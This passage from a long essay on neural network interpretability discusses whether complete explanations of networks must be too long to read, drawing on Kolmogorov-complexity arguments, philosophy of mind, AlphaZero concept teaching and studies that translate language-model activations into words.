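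In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reached a similar view from the history of AI. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision tried to build in their own knowledge, but general methods of search and learning eventually did better by using more computation. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect an endlessly complex world. He was advising researchers on what to build into a system, and the history he cites is good evidence that experts can't write such contents down in advance. But people may find it easier to follow them once a network has learned them.

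If an explanation is long because the world is complex, switching to another kind of model won't shorten it. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* illustrates this with a diagram in which the season affects both the rain and a sprinkler, and either can wet the pavement. The diagram looks easy to understand because its nodes are labelled with words. With random strings in their place, a reader would have to work out what each node stood for, just as with a neuron. A commenter objected that size matters when one model has five unlabelled parameters and the other has 5,000. But nobody can follow a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion.

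Lillicrap and Kording recommend that, for now, people understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule. But networks that share all three can work in quite different ways, as Zhang and colleagues found when they trained on random labels. The difference came from the data, which are often also too long to read. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, calculated that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

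### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turned the worry about length into a theorem. They call it a quadrilemma, because it rules out having all four of the following at once:

- a complex environment, in which the correct outputs are hard to describe;
- an AI that performs well;
- an explanation that people can interpret;
- complete faithfulness of that explanation to the AI's behaviour.

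Suzuki and Wang measure the complexity of an output y by its Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y when given the input x. They measure the AI's error as −log₂ Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives the correct output. The error is zero if the AI is certain to be right, and it rises by one bit each time the probability halves. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the AI's probability for every possible output to any desired precision. Interpretability is hard to define, so they replace it with shortness, reasoning that nobody can interpret an explanation that is too long to read or remember.

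If the explanation is ℓ bits long, the theorem is

ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. The logarithm of ℓ is tiny compared with ℓ. So, roughly, the length of the explanation plus the cost of the errors is at least the complexity of the correct output.

The proof shows that an explanation and a code for the AI's errors together describe the output:

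1. A computer can use a completely faithful explanation to work out how probable the AI makes each output.
2. Given these probabilities, a standard coding method assigns short codewords to likely outputs and long ones to unlikely outputs. The codeword for y has at most −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits.
3. The explanation and the codeword, with a fixed decoding program and a few bits to mark where the explanation ends, make up a program that prints y.
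4. By definition, no program that prints y is shorter than C(y|x).

In the table of 10,000 names with random digits, for example, let the input be the list of names and the correct output the list of digits. That output almost certainly has a complexity of about 33,219 bits. A network that has memorised the table makes no errors, so its explanation needs about 33,190 bits, ignoring the constant. If a network guesses every digit, its errors amount to 33,219 bits, but one sentence explains it completely. If a network has memorised the first 5,000 digits and guesses the rest, its errors amount to about 16,610 bits and its explanation needs about as many.

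### When the bound is large

This example works because it treats the whole list as a single output. If each name were a separate input, the bound would almost disappear. A program can always print an answer by quoting it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. A single digit takes less than four bits, and a mammogram label with four possible values takes two. A chatbot's 300-word reply takes only about 12,000 bits, at seven bits per character, and for that input the theorem can't require an explanation much longer than the reply itself. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation covering every input must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation for any one input, but this gives only a small bound if the bound for each input is small.

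A long output isn't enough to require a long explanation either. Suppose the correct output is a fresh series of 1,000 coin tosses. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible AI's errors account for 1,000 bits, and "every toss is fair" explains that AI completely. Suzuki and Wang show that if one replaces complexity with entropy, the standard measure of randomness, the inequality implies nothing about the length of explanations. Their example of a strong bound is a system whose single correct output is a long string without a pattern. The bound is therefore large when the input determines a long output that no short program could produce. A large collection of unrelated facts, like those about balloons, fits this description.

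We can get such an output from an ordinary language model by treating its answers to many questions as one output, which the theorem allows. If a model reliably answers questions about 100 million unrelated facts correctly, at 20 bits per fact, a complete explanation would need about two billion bits. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night takes in about four billion bits a year, so this explanation would take six months to read. Remembering it would be far harder, since the record they cite for reciting π is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

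They also suggest adding the network's internal states to the output, which extends the theorem from behavioural faithfulness to explanatory faithfulness. The activations for one mammogram take up much more space than its label, so the bound could be large even for a single image. But the quality of the AI's answers then hardly matters, and the theorem reduces to the claim that a full account of the internal steps can't be shorter than the shortest full account of them. That shortest length depends on how far the weights can be compressed, which the theorem doesn't determine.

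The constant c matters for human readers because it depends on the program that interprets the explanation. A reader who already knows about balloons needs only to be told that the network knows what most adults know, rather than given a list of facts. By the estimate that Lillicrap and Kording cite, an interpreting program with just an English speaker's knowledge of the language would contain more than eight million bits. The bound would then imply nothing about outputs simpler than that. It is most relevant to networks that know a great deal that their readers don't.

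Suzuki and Wang accept that in practice nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is. If someone wrote a short program that performed as well as a large language model, that would show the environment was simple, and the quadrilemma would not arise. They think such a program is unlikely, because programs were bad at generating text until large models arrived. This evidence is reasonable, but like Lillicrap and Kording's, it shows only that people have looked for a short description and not found one.

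### Long but readable

The theorem is about length, so it applies to understanding only if long explanations are unintelligible. Suzuki and Wang assume that any long explanation is. They consider the objection that a long text can be easy to follow if it is regular, such as "01" written a million times, and reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. But a long text can also be irregular and readable. An encyclopaedia, for example, has no short equivalent, and people understand any article they look up.

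In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019), who cautions that he is interpreting Olah's beliefs, says that Olah compared interpretability to decompiling a program. Decompiling means recovering readable source code from machine instructions. The code recovered from a network might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would still be faithful to the network and people could understand it. Olah's reason was that networks seem to learn meaningful features, so researchers willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them all.

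The kernel had more than 25 million lines at the time. Reading it at Suzuki and Wang's pace would take more than a year without sleep, and probably nobody has read all of it. Yet programmers understand it well enough to repair and extend it, because each can learn one part and rely on others for the rest. So the kernel is a good counterexample to the claim that people can't understand a system if its full description is too long for one person to read.

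The kernel example doesn't show that networks can also be understood one part at a time. Programmers divided the kernel into parts so that they could work on one without studying the others, and they chose names to help each other understand the code. Training isn't designed to make networks readable in these ways. If a network consisted of 1,000 rules that could all affect one another, a reader would have 499,500 pairs of rules to consider, even if each rule was simple. The readability of a long explanation therefore depends on how far its parts can be understood separately.

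### The blueprint and the engine

Some researchers think we shouldn't worry about the length of a complete explanation. In the running notes *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq compares people trying to understand the language model GPT-4 to a 17th-century scholar trying to understand a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs to learn the principle of the combustion engine to see how the car can move at all, and can do without a blueprint of every plate and cable. Similarly, Bushnaq wants to know how any program could talk, ideally well enough to write a sketch of one by hand.

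The principle of the engine fits on a page, and it stays the same however many cables the car has. If networks have principles like this, people could understand the networks without an explanation as long as Suzuki and Wang describe. But one commenter doubted that networks have such principles. They guessed that any short sketch of a language model would disappoint, and that the illuminating account, if there was one, would be tremendously complex. Another would settle for the principles alone, or for a hand-written program that could talk in a toy language, because the full ability to use language seemed to have too much structure for anyone to build from scratch.

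The participants considered TinyStories, a set of very small language models trained on simple children's stories. The smallest one they discussed has a single layer and 21 million weights, and it writes grammatical but incoherent stories. One participant proposed trying to explain such a model completely, as code with some lookup tables, and then asking whether the result felt compressed. Another guessed that the result would be tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. The weights take up 42 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the explanation might well be longer than the weights.

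Jason Gross, who has worked on formal proofs about how networks behave, replied to Bushnaq that an explanation's length should be compared with the trace of the network running on all its training data, not with the list of weights. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication for each word the network processes, so for a model trained on a trillion words, the trace is about a trillion times as long as the list of weights. An explanation longer than the weights could still be far shorter than the trace, and it could show why the network behaves as it does, which the weights alone do not.

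Gross also questioned the comparison with the scholar. Someone who knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands could follow a frame-by-frame account of the moving car and see that such motion is possible. Their only difficulty would be holding the whole account in their head. For networks, we already have the corresponding building blocks, which are arithmetic operations.

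This is a better measure of what an explanation achieves, but it doesn't make the explanation shorter. A trillionth of an astronomical length can still be more than anyone could read. If the problem is fitting the explanation into one's head, as Gross says, then its length does matter, and a short principle like that of the engine would be what the scholar needs.

### Does the explanation have to grow with the network?

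Sarkar argues that because people can absorb only so much information, explanations have to leave out more as models grow. Sarkar also claims that anything short of a complete listing of weights and activations loses information about how a model made a prediction. That is too strong, because a rule that reproduces those numbers exactly loses nothing. Explanations have to leave out more as networks grow only if the incompressible part of a network grows too.

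Part of the explanation probably does get longer as models grow, since larger models can store more facts. But storing more facts doesn't require a longer explanation of how the network uses them. A telephone directory for a city of a million people is a thousand times as long as one for a town of a thousand, but the instructions for finding a number are the same. A complete explanation of the directory has to include every entry, but someone who knows only the instructions still understands how it works and can check any entry without reading the others.

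Lillicrap and Kording make a similar division between compact principles and incompressible data, although their principles describe how a network learns, not how it works after training. For a trained network, the division is useful only if most of the explanation's length comes from facts. Go is a harder case than the telephone directory because its long tail consists of rules for choosing moves, and a new rule can change when the old ones apply. One participant in the discussion with Bushnaq suspected that language models are mostly vast collections of such rules, except where a task has a simple algorithm, as modular arithmetic does. If that suspicion is right, the description of the mechanism itself would get longer as the network improved.

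Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers the claim that faithful explanations must grow with the system until they are useless. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity doesn't discourage biologists. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it mostly concerns how easily researchers can investigate networks. Complete access to a system doesn't shorten its shortest description, and people designed the architecture but not the weights. Biology is more helpful as an example of partial explanation, since physiologists can explain how the heart pumps blood without describing every cell.

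### Complete and partial explanations

The length argument is convincing against one version of explanatory optimism, the claim that a single person could grasp a complete and exact explanation of any capable network. No person could grasp such an explanation of a network that has learned billions of bits of unrelated facts. The argument also works against the strong principle if every fact counts as important. But the strong principle may survive if the important things are how the network stores and uses facts, and what kinds of facts it knows.

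The argument does not apply to partial or approximate explanations. Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts that matter for a given purpose, and they leave any limits on incomplete explanations to future work. Sarkar makes a similar point about everyday life, where an employee can adequately explain being late by saying the bus was cancelled, without recounting every thought that morning.

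Lillicrap and Kording are less hopeful about approximate descriptions of complex abilities. They argue that temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be different and carry traces of events since birth, so they conclude that no compact summary could do what the brain does in a complicated environment. But an explanation doesn't have to be able to perform the network's task, just as instructions for using a telephone directory don't have to include the numbers.

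The weak principle therefore survives, although the argument doesn't guarantee that explaining most of what matters would take few words. If the value of a network's rules fell off as slowly as in the illustration for Go, a reader would need 237,000 of them to account for 90% of its performance. For a safety engineer worried about rare behaviour, an explanation that is exact about one property may be more useful than one that is roughly right about everything. For example, knowing that every entry in the memorised table is a digit is enough to be sure that the table never returns a letter. That explanation is short and covers all 10,000 names. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because nobody could use it to work out the digits.

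## Could a network use concepts that no human can grasp?

A short explanation can still be unintelligible if it relies on a concept that the reader cannot form. People might be unable to grasp some of the concepts that networks use, just as the rat in the maze cannot grasp prime numbers.

### Unfamiliar and alien concepts

People could learn most of the concepts they lack. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), and English speakers can pick up the distinction in minutes. Other concepts take longer. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on AI safety, gives the example of a physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. People at that time lacked the mathematics and physics that electronics builds on, but they could have learned them, because their brains were much the same as ours.

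For Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, a concept counts as alien only if no human could learn it, even with help. Many writers use the word more loosely. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe some chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction under the stricter definition.

The strict sense is hard to apply, because someone who fails to learn a concept in a week might learn it in a year. Even many failed lessons therefore can't prove that a concept is alien, though a single successful one would prove that it is learnable.

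### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger describes a graph that Olah used to predict how easy networks will be to interpret as they become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Larger ones are harder because, Olah suggested, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. With still more capacity, the concepts become clearer. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older, weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human level, after which their concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien.

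The comparison between the two classifiers is some evidence for the rising part of the curve. The fall at the end is a conjecture, and Hubinger's account gives no data for it. Hubinger also suspects that the fall would disappear if the person interpreting the network had help from AI systems. Such help would support explanatory optimism only if the AI taught the person the concept, which would show that humans can learn it. A person who receives only the AI's verdict still doesn't understand the concept.

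*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that AI is likely to develop concepts unfamiliar to people in some areas but not in others. A network that has learned to recognise dogs probably can't improve much on the features that people use, because people decide what counts as a dog. Concepts in physics and mathematics have more room for improvement. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' theoretical concepts with more useful ones, and a very capable AI might continue the process. It might also invent concepts for new activities, as the inventors of chess had to invent the pawn.

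This argument supports the claim that advanced networks will have unfamiliar concepts, but it only weakly supports the claim that they will have alien ones, because people learned every replacement concept in the history of physics. However, their success is little evidence about whether there are better concepts that no human could learn, since physicists wouldn't have adopted them.

### Locating a representation without interpreting it

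Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that people have no adequate concept for. They separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified it when they can locate it, say when it is active, and change it with predictable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes.

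Suppose a direction in a language model's activations responds strongly to certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social interactions, and that suppressing it changes how the model plans. Researchers could refer to the direction by its coordinates, measure its distance from other directions and predict the effects of changing it, all without knowing what the proofs, music and interactions have in common.

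Scientists often trace something before they know what it is. Gregor Mendel traced hereditary factors through generations of peas long before anyone knew what the factors were. Tracing a pattern in a network can likewise be separated from understanding it. This is useful for safety because an engineer can monitor or suppress a dangerous pattern without knowing what it means.

It is less clear that a xeno-representation would be an alien concept. The definition refers to the concepts people have available, so it seems to cover anything people haven't learned yet. Pierucci and colleagues say they are interested in something stronger than unfamiliar ideas that people can understand once they see them. But they also hope researchers will eventually understand some xeno-representations, and those would not have been alien in the strict sense.

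Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for structures that recur reliably across many contexts, that affect the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on them, and that nobody can label well. Researchers can demonstrate the first two properties, but failing to find a good label might only reflect a flaw in the labelling method. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate could later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. They report no confirmed cases, only hypothetical examples. In the simplest example, a representation makes distant words more likely to share a feature of spelling, and they say that people could describe this regularity completely.

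### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a network has more possible properties than people could ever describe. It has five steps:

1. At a given point in its calculation, a network is in one of a set Z of possible internal states.
2. A property divides these states into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a subset of Z.
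3. Anything that people can write down, in words, formulas or code, is a finite string of symbols. One could list all such strings in order of length, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. If activations can be any real number, Z is infinite, and by Cantor's theorem no numbered list can contain all the subsets of an infinite set.
5. So some properties have no finite description.

Cantor's proof of the fourth step starts with a numbered list of properties that is supposed to be complete. If we choose a different state for each number, we can define a new property that the nth state has exactly when it lacks the nth property on the list. The new property differs from every property on the list, so the list was not complete.

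The mathematics is correct, but it isn't specific to networks. The height of the mercury in a thermometer can also be any real number within a range, so a thermometer has indescribable properties too, but that doesn't mean it uses alien concepts. The argument also applies to human brains. It covers every possible way of dividing up a system's states, and almost all of these divisions are arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues say this themselves, and they count something as a representation only if the model reliably uses it.

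They also concede that real networks are finite. An activation stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values. There are 2^65,536 ways to divide those values into two groups, and describing a typical division takes about 65,536 bits. In a real network, then, every division can be described, and the gap is between those with short descriptions and those with long ones. Explanations too long to hold in mind are a separate problem.

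Any representation that a real network uses has a finite description, made up of the weights and a procedure for reading the representation off the activations. For example, the procedure might be to run the network up to its twentieth layer, measure how far the activations point in a certain direction, and check whether the result is above 3. So no real representation is one of the indescribable properties, and counting properties can't settle whether a network could use concepts that no human can grasp. The procedure identifies a representation without interpreting it, so people may still be unable to understand some representations.

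### Cognitive closure

Philosophers debated the limits of human concepts long before large neural networks existed. In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), Colin McGinn called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and a human can grasp things that a monkey can't, but McGinn saw no reason to think that humans can grasp every property. He also stressed that a property is no less real because some creature can't conceive of it.

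Noam Chomsky had made a similar point in *Reflections on Language* (1975). He distinguished problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when people first raised them. He argued that humans can develop rich scientific theories from limited evidence only because their biology inclines them towards certain kinds of theory. The same inclination must make other kinds hard or impossible to reach. On his view, it is a matter of luck whether the true theory of a subject is one that humans can reach.

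These arguments make it plausible that human thought has some limits, but they don't show that trained networks exceed them. McGinn thought that people could not grasp the property of the brain that explains consciousness, because they know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through observation. Researchers don't face this difficulty with networks, because they can inspect every step of the computation, and each step is ordinary arithmetic. Chomsky's argument applies to networks only if training can lead them to theories that human biology prevents people from forming. That is possible, but language models learn mostly from text that people wrote using human concepts.

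Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) argues that no amount of objective knowledge would tell a human what echolocation is like for a bat. But scientists can work out which echoes a bat distinguishes and how it uses them to catch a moth, and explaining a network requires the same kind of knowledge. Someone who has never seen colour can still learn which wavelengths a camera separates. Nagel also concluded that some facts are beyond the reach of human concepts. That would matter more for networks, but his example was about what a bat experiences, not how it works.

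### Can people understand whatever they can simulate?

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that humans are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any being can understand. He compares minds to general-purpose computers, which can run any other computer's programs if they have enough time and memory. In his view, another intelligence might think faster or remember more than people do, but people can make up the difference with tools. Deutsch thinks that claiming other beings can understand some part of nature that humans never could is like appealing to the supernatural.

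If Deutsch is right, there are no alien concepts. The comparison with computers does show that a person with enough paper and time could simulate any network by carrying out every multiplication in it. But a person can simulate a computation without understanding it. Someone who worked through the full trace of the mammogram classifier might still have no idea why the label was right. John Searle made the same point in 1980 by imagining a person in a room who gives sensible answers to questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding Chinese.

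A defender of Deutsch could reply that if some superior mind understands the network, and that mind is also a computation, a person could simulate the mind as well as the network. But then the understanding would belong to the simulated mind, or perhaps to the person and the paper together, rather than to the person alone. Similarly, someone could train rats to press levers in the pattern of logic gates and connect them into a machine that finds prime numbers, but none of the rats would know what a prime number was.

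Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that people can turn whatever they are able to compute into ideas they can use. His evidence is that people invent explanations, criticise them and build new concepts on old ones, which is how they came to understand quantum mechanics, a subject that has little to do with what their ancestors needed to survive. This is better evidence than the analogy with computers, because it concerns understanding directly. It shows that people can extend their concepts a very long way, but not that they can do so without limit. The successes are again a biased sample, since nobody can list the theories that people have been unable to conceive.

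### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

Donald Davidson objected to the notion of an alien way of thinking in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974). He assumed that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, so that two schemes differ only if people can't translate between the languages. But if nothing in a creature's behaviour can be translated, Davidson doubted that there is any reason to think it is speaking at all. He also rejected the reply that its sentences might be largely true even though nobody can translate them. He argued that we can't understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from being able to say, in our own language, what would make it true.

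He also considered languages that we can translate only in part. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things, or we couldn't work out what their words mean. Where the translation fails, nothing settles whether the speaker has a different concept or just a different belief about the same thing.

Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a world in which everybody has the lifelong mental age of a nine-year-old, as some people do in ours, and can't learn general relativity. A philosopher in that world could use Davidson's argument to conclude that there is nothing its inhabitants couldn't conceive, but would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think our position is any different.

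Nagel's reply succeeds against the claim that whatever exists must be conceivable to us, but Davidson's argument is still useful as a warning about evidence. Harding's first test for representation is whether activations carry information about a property, and researchers can't apply it in the usual way without specifying the property. They could define the property as "whatever makes this direction active", but then the test is trivial. So the less anyone can say about what a pattern tracks, the weaker the grounds for calling it a concept rather than a by-product of the calculation. Interventions help by showing that the network uses the pattern, but they don't show that it uses the pattern to represent anything.

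A language model is also unlikely to have a completely foreign conceptual scheme, because it converses in human languages. Any alien concepts it has must exist alongside many familiar ones. Davidson's argument is weakest against such isolated cases, because researchers could notice an unfamiliar concept by contrast with the familiar ones.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct experiment is to take a concept from a superhuman network and try to teach it to people, since a successful lesson proves that the concept is learnable. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; final version in *PNAS*, 2025) with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

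AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that the network encodes each concept as a direction in its activations. To find a concept's direction, they looked for the vector whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values while satisfying a set of constraints that describe the concept. Minimising this sum sets many entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Some concepts were dynamic, meaning they motivate a plan over several moves rather than just describing one position.

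To check the concepts for novelty, they then compared the activations from AlphaZero's own games with those from human games, and kept the concepts that contained information found only in AlphaZero's games. To check that a concept could be taught, they tested whether it helped another AI system that didn't already have it. They turned the concepts that passed both tests into chess puzzles.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, tried to solve puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tried again, and all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the side of the board where the attack is happening. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they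 understood and appreciated such plans.

The experiment shows that a network can have useful concepts that the best human players lack but can learn. This is evidence against the idea that anything superhuman must be incomprehensible. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles rather than from learning the concepts. The researchers also taught by example and didn't name the concepts, so a player might learn to find the right moves without being able to say what they have in common.

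The study could not have found concepts that no human can grasp, even if AlphaZero had them. Schut and colleagues treat something as a concept only if it can be taught to another agent, and they discarded the ones that their AI learner couldn't use. Their method also misses any concept that isn't a direction in AlphaZero's activation space. They report that the concepts they kept often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. Grandmasters have the best chance of learning concepts like these, so we can infer little from the result about the concepts that the filters removed.

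Part of AlphaZero's strength may involve no unfamiliar concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that a system can also be superhuman through computing power alone. For example, it could beat a human player by examining a million more positions.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words to understand AI, because networks and humans divide up the world differently even where they seem to agree. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive and negative opinions and label it "sentiment", they may assume it matches the human concept and overlook systematic differences. Using a new word would remind them to look for those differences.

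They consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new idea by combining old ones. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, but say the description could be long and awkward. Without the word "house", people could still describe what they meant every time, but they would find it much harder to form ideas like "courthouse" and "houseboat".

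That concession helps the optimist. If every concept in a network has a description in ordinary words, the obstacles to understanding it are length and inconvenience, which good teaching can often overcome. But Hewitt and colleagues don't defend the concession in detail, and a description made of familiar words can still be beyond a reader, much as a rat wouldn't benefit from hearing that a prime number has exactly two divisors.

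They also point out that a new word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't make them understand it. For understanding, they borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's principle that learners make progress with ideas just beyond what they can manage alone. This is why Schut and colleagues chose world champions as students. On this view, whether people can understand a concept depends on what they already know, so one generation might understand a concept that the previous one could not.

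Hewitt and colleagues think that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as models improve, though some people expect it to close. They mention adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mean nothing to a person but drastically alter a network's response. They also mention move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. In their view, nobody has yet identified the general idea behind the move. A single surprising move is weak evidence of an unfamiliar concept, though, because it could also have come from search.

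In their own experiment, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, until prompts containing the word produced the intended responses. They used two of the words to convey human ideas to the model about how long and how varied its answers should be. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, and using it gave some insight into which responses the model favours. The method can therefore convey information from humans to the model and from the model to humans, but none of these ideas is close to the limits of human understanding.

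### How much of an activation can words convey?

If much of what a network represents were alien, one would expect a lot to be lost when someone describes its activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, provide a way to measure the loss. They used two copies of a language model. One copy receives an activation vector h from the original model and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

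1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many examples. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 is perfect.

Before this training, the copies were trained on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the later training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three models from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers then checked whether the exact wording of the descriptions contained hidden information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their meaning.

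The descriptions also capture something that the model uses. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who grabs a carrot. Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, turned the edited description back into a vector, and used it to alter the model's activations. About half the time, the model then completed the rhyme with the new theme.

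A score of 60% to 80% does not mean that people can understand that share of what the model represents. The score treats all variation as equally important, but a small part of an activation may control a crucial decision. More seriously, a copy of the model reconstructs the vector. A phrase might be enough for the copy to recover one of the model's concepts while conveying much less to a person. The paraphrasing test rules out a secret code in the wording, but it does not rule out this reliance on concepts that the two copies share.

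The descriptions are also readable partly because the researchers used summaries to train the model that writes them. In early experiments without this training, some runs produced garbled text even as the scores rose. The finished descriptions usually get the theme of a passage right, but they often invent details, such as the name of a king that the text never mentions.

The remaining 20% to 40% may also be understandable to humans. Scores were still rising steadily with the logarithm of training time, and some of what is missing may be detail that would take too many words to write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't put it into language. Their example is a hidden trigger that the model can't report but that other methods can detect. A person could still understand such a trigger once someone found it.

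A second study gives a much smaller number. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the activity that a model is ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions can account for. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of the directions were active at a time, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

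That small share has a disproportionate effect on what the model says. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then tried to change its answer by replacing the representation of one sport with that of another. On average, only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation lay in the J-space. Replacing just this part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the rest.

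The J-space consists of what the model is disposed to say, which is different from what people could say about the model, so people may still be able to understand activity outside it. If they couldn't, networks would be overwhelmingly incomprehensible. In one experiment, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, it supplied one, although "adjective" did not appear in its J-space. When asked to name the part of speech, it had "adjective" in its J-space while reading the same words. To continue the passage, the model used a distinction that schoolchildren learn, although it wasn't ready to name that distinction.

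When Gurnee and colleagues sorted the model's features, most of those outside the J-space concerned grammar and routine bookkeeping. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space plays no part in speaking fluently, recalling simple facts or using correct grammar. The 10% figure for verbalisable activity leaves out ideas that need more than one token to express, so the true share may be higher.

The two numbers come from different methods, models and baselines, so the difference between them is meaningless. But they are consistent with the idea that a model can readily put into words only a little of what it represents, while an outside observer could describe much more. Neither study found a representation that seemed beyond human understanding, though neither had a way to recognise one.

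Both studies also concern language models, and there are strong reasons to expect these to share human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that those reasons weaken when networks learn mainly from one another. They cite experiments by Satwik Kottur and colleagues, in which AI agents trained to cooperate developed signals that worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. Jason Lee and colleagues started with agents that communicated in human language, and found that the agents' messages drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at the task. A private code can still express ordinary ideas, so these experiments are not evidence of alien concepts. They do suggest that the results from language models may not carry over to systems that learn less from human writing.

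### From a network's results to human understanding

People can sometimes understand what advanced AI systems produce. Pierucci and colleagues mention that in 2026 an internal model at the AI company OpenAI disproved a long-standing conjecture about Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem. This problem in geometry asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians outside the company then checked and analysed the argument, which required them to follow it. This shows that an AI system can go beyond what experts had found and still express the result in concepts that experts can use. But a proof is an output written for readers to check, and the system may have found it by a process very different from the reasoning in the finished text.

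Most networks don't produce anything like a proof. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) asks whether scientists who use a network to predict something thereby understand why it happens. One of his examples is a set of networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their builders put almost no knowledge of meteorology into them. He considers a scientist who knows how to train and run such a network but not how it works inside.

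On his account, the scientist understands why a storm occurred only after finding an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accepting it with good reason, and being able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different conditions. From the network, the scientist gets only the argument that the atmosphere was in a certain state and behaves according to the network's function f, and so there was a storm. This argument would explain the storm if f could be broken down into laws, causes or mechanisms, but the scientist typically doesn't know whether it can.

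Beisbart discusses an apparent exception. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets and moons and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The network supplied an important part of the explanation, but people had provided the concepts needed to recognise it.

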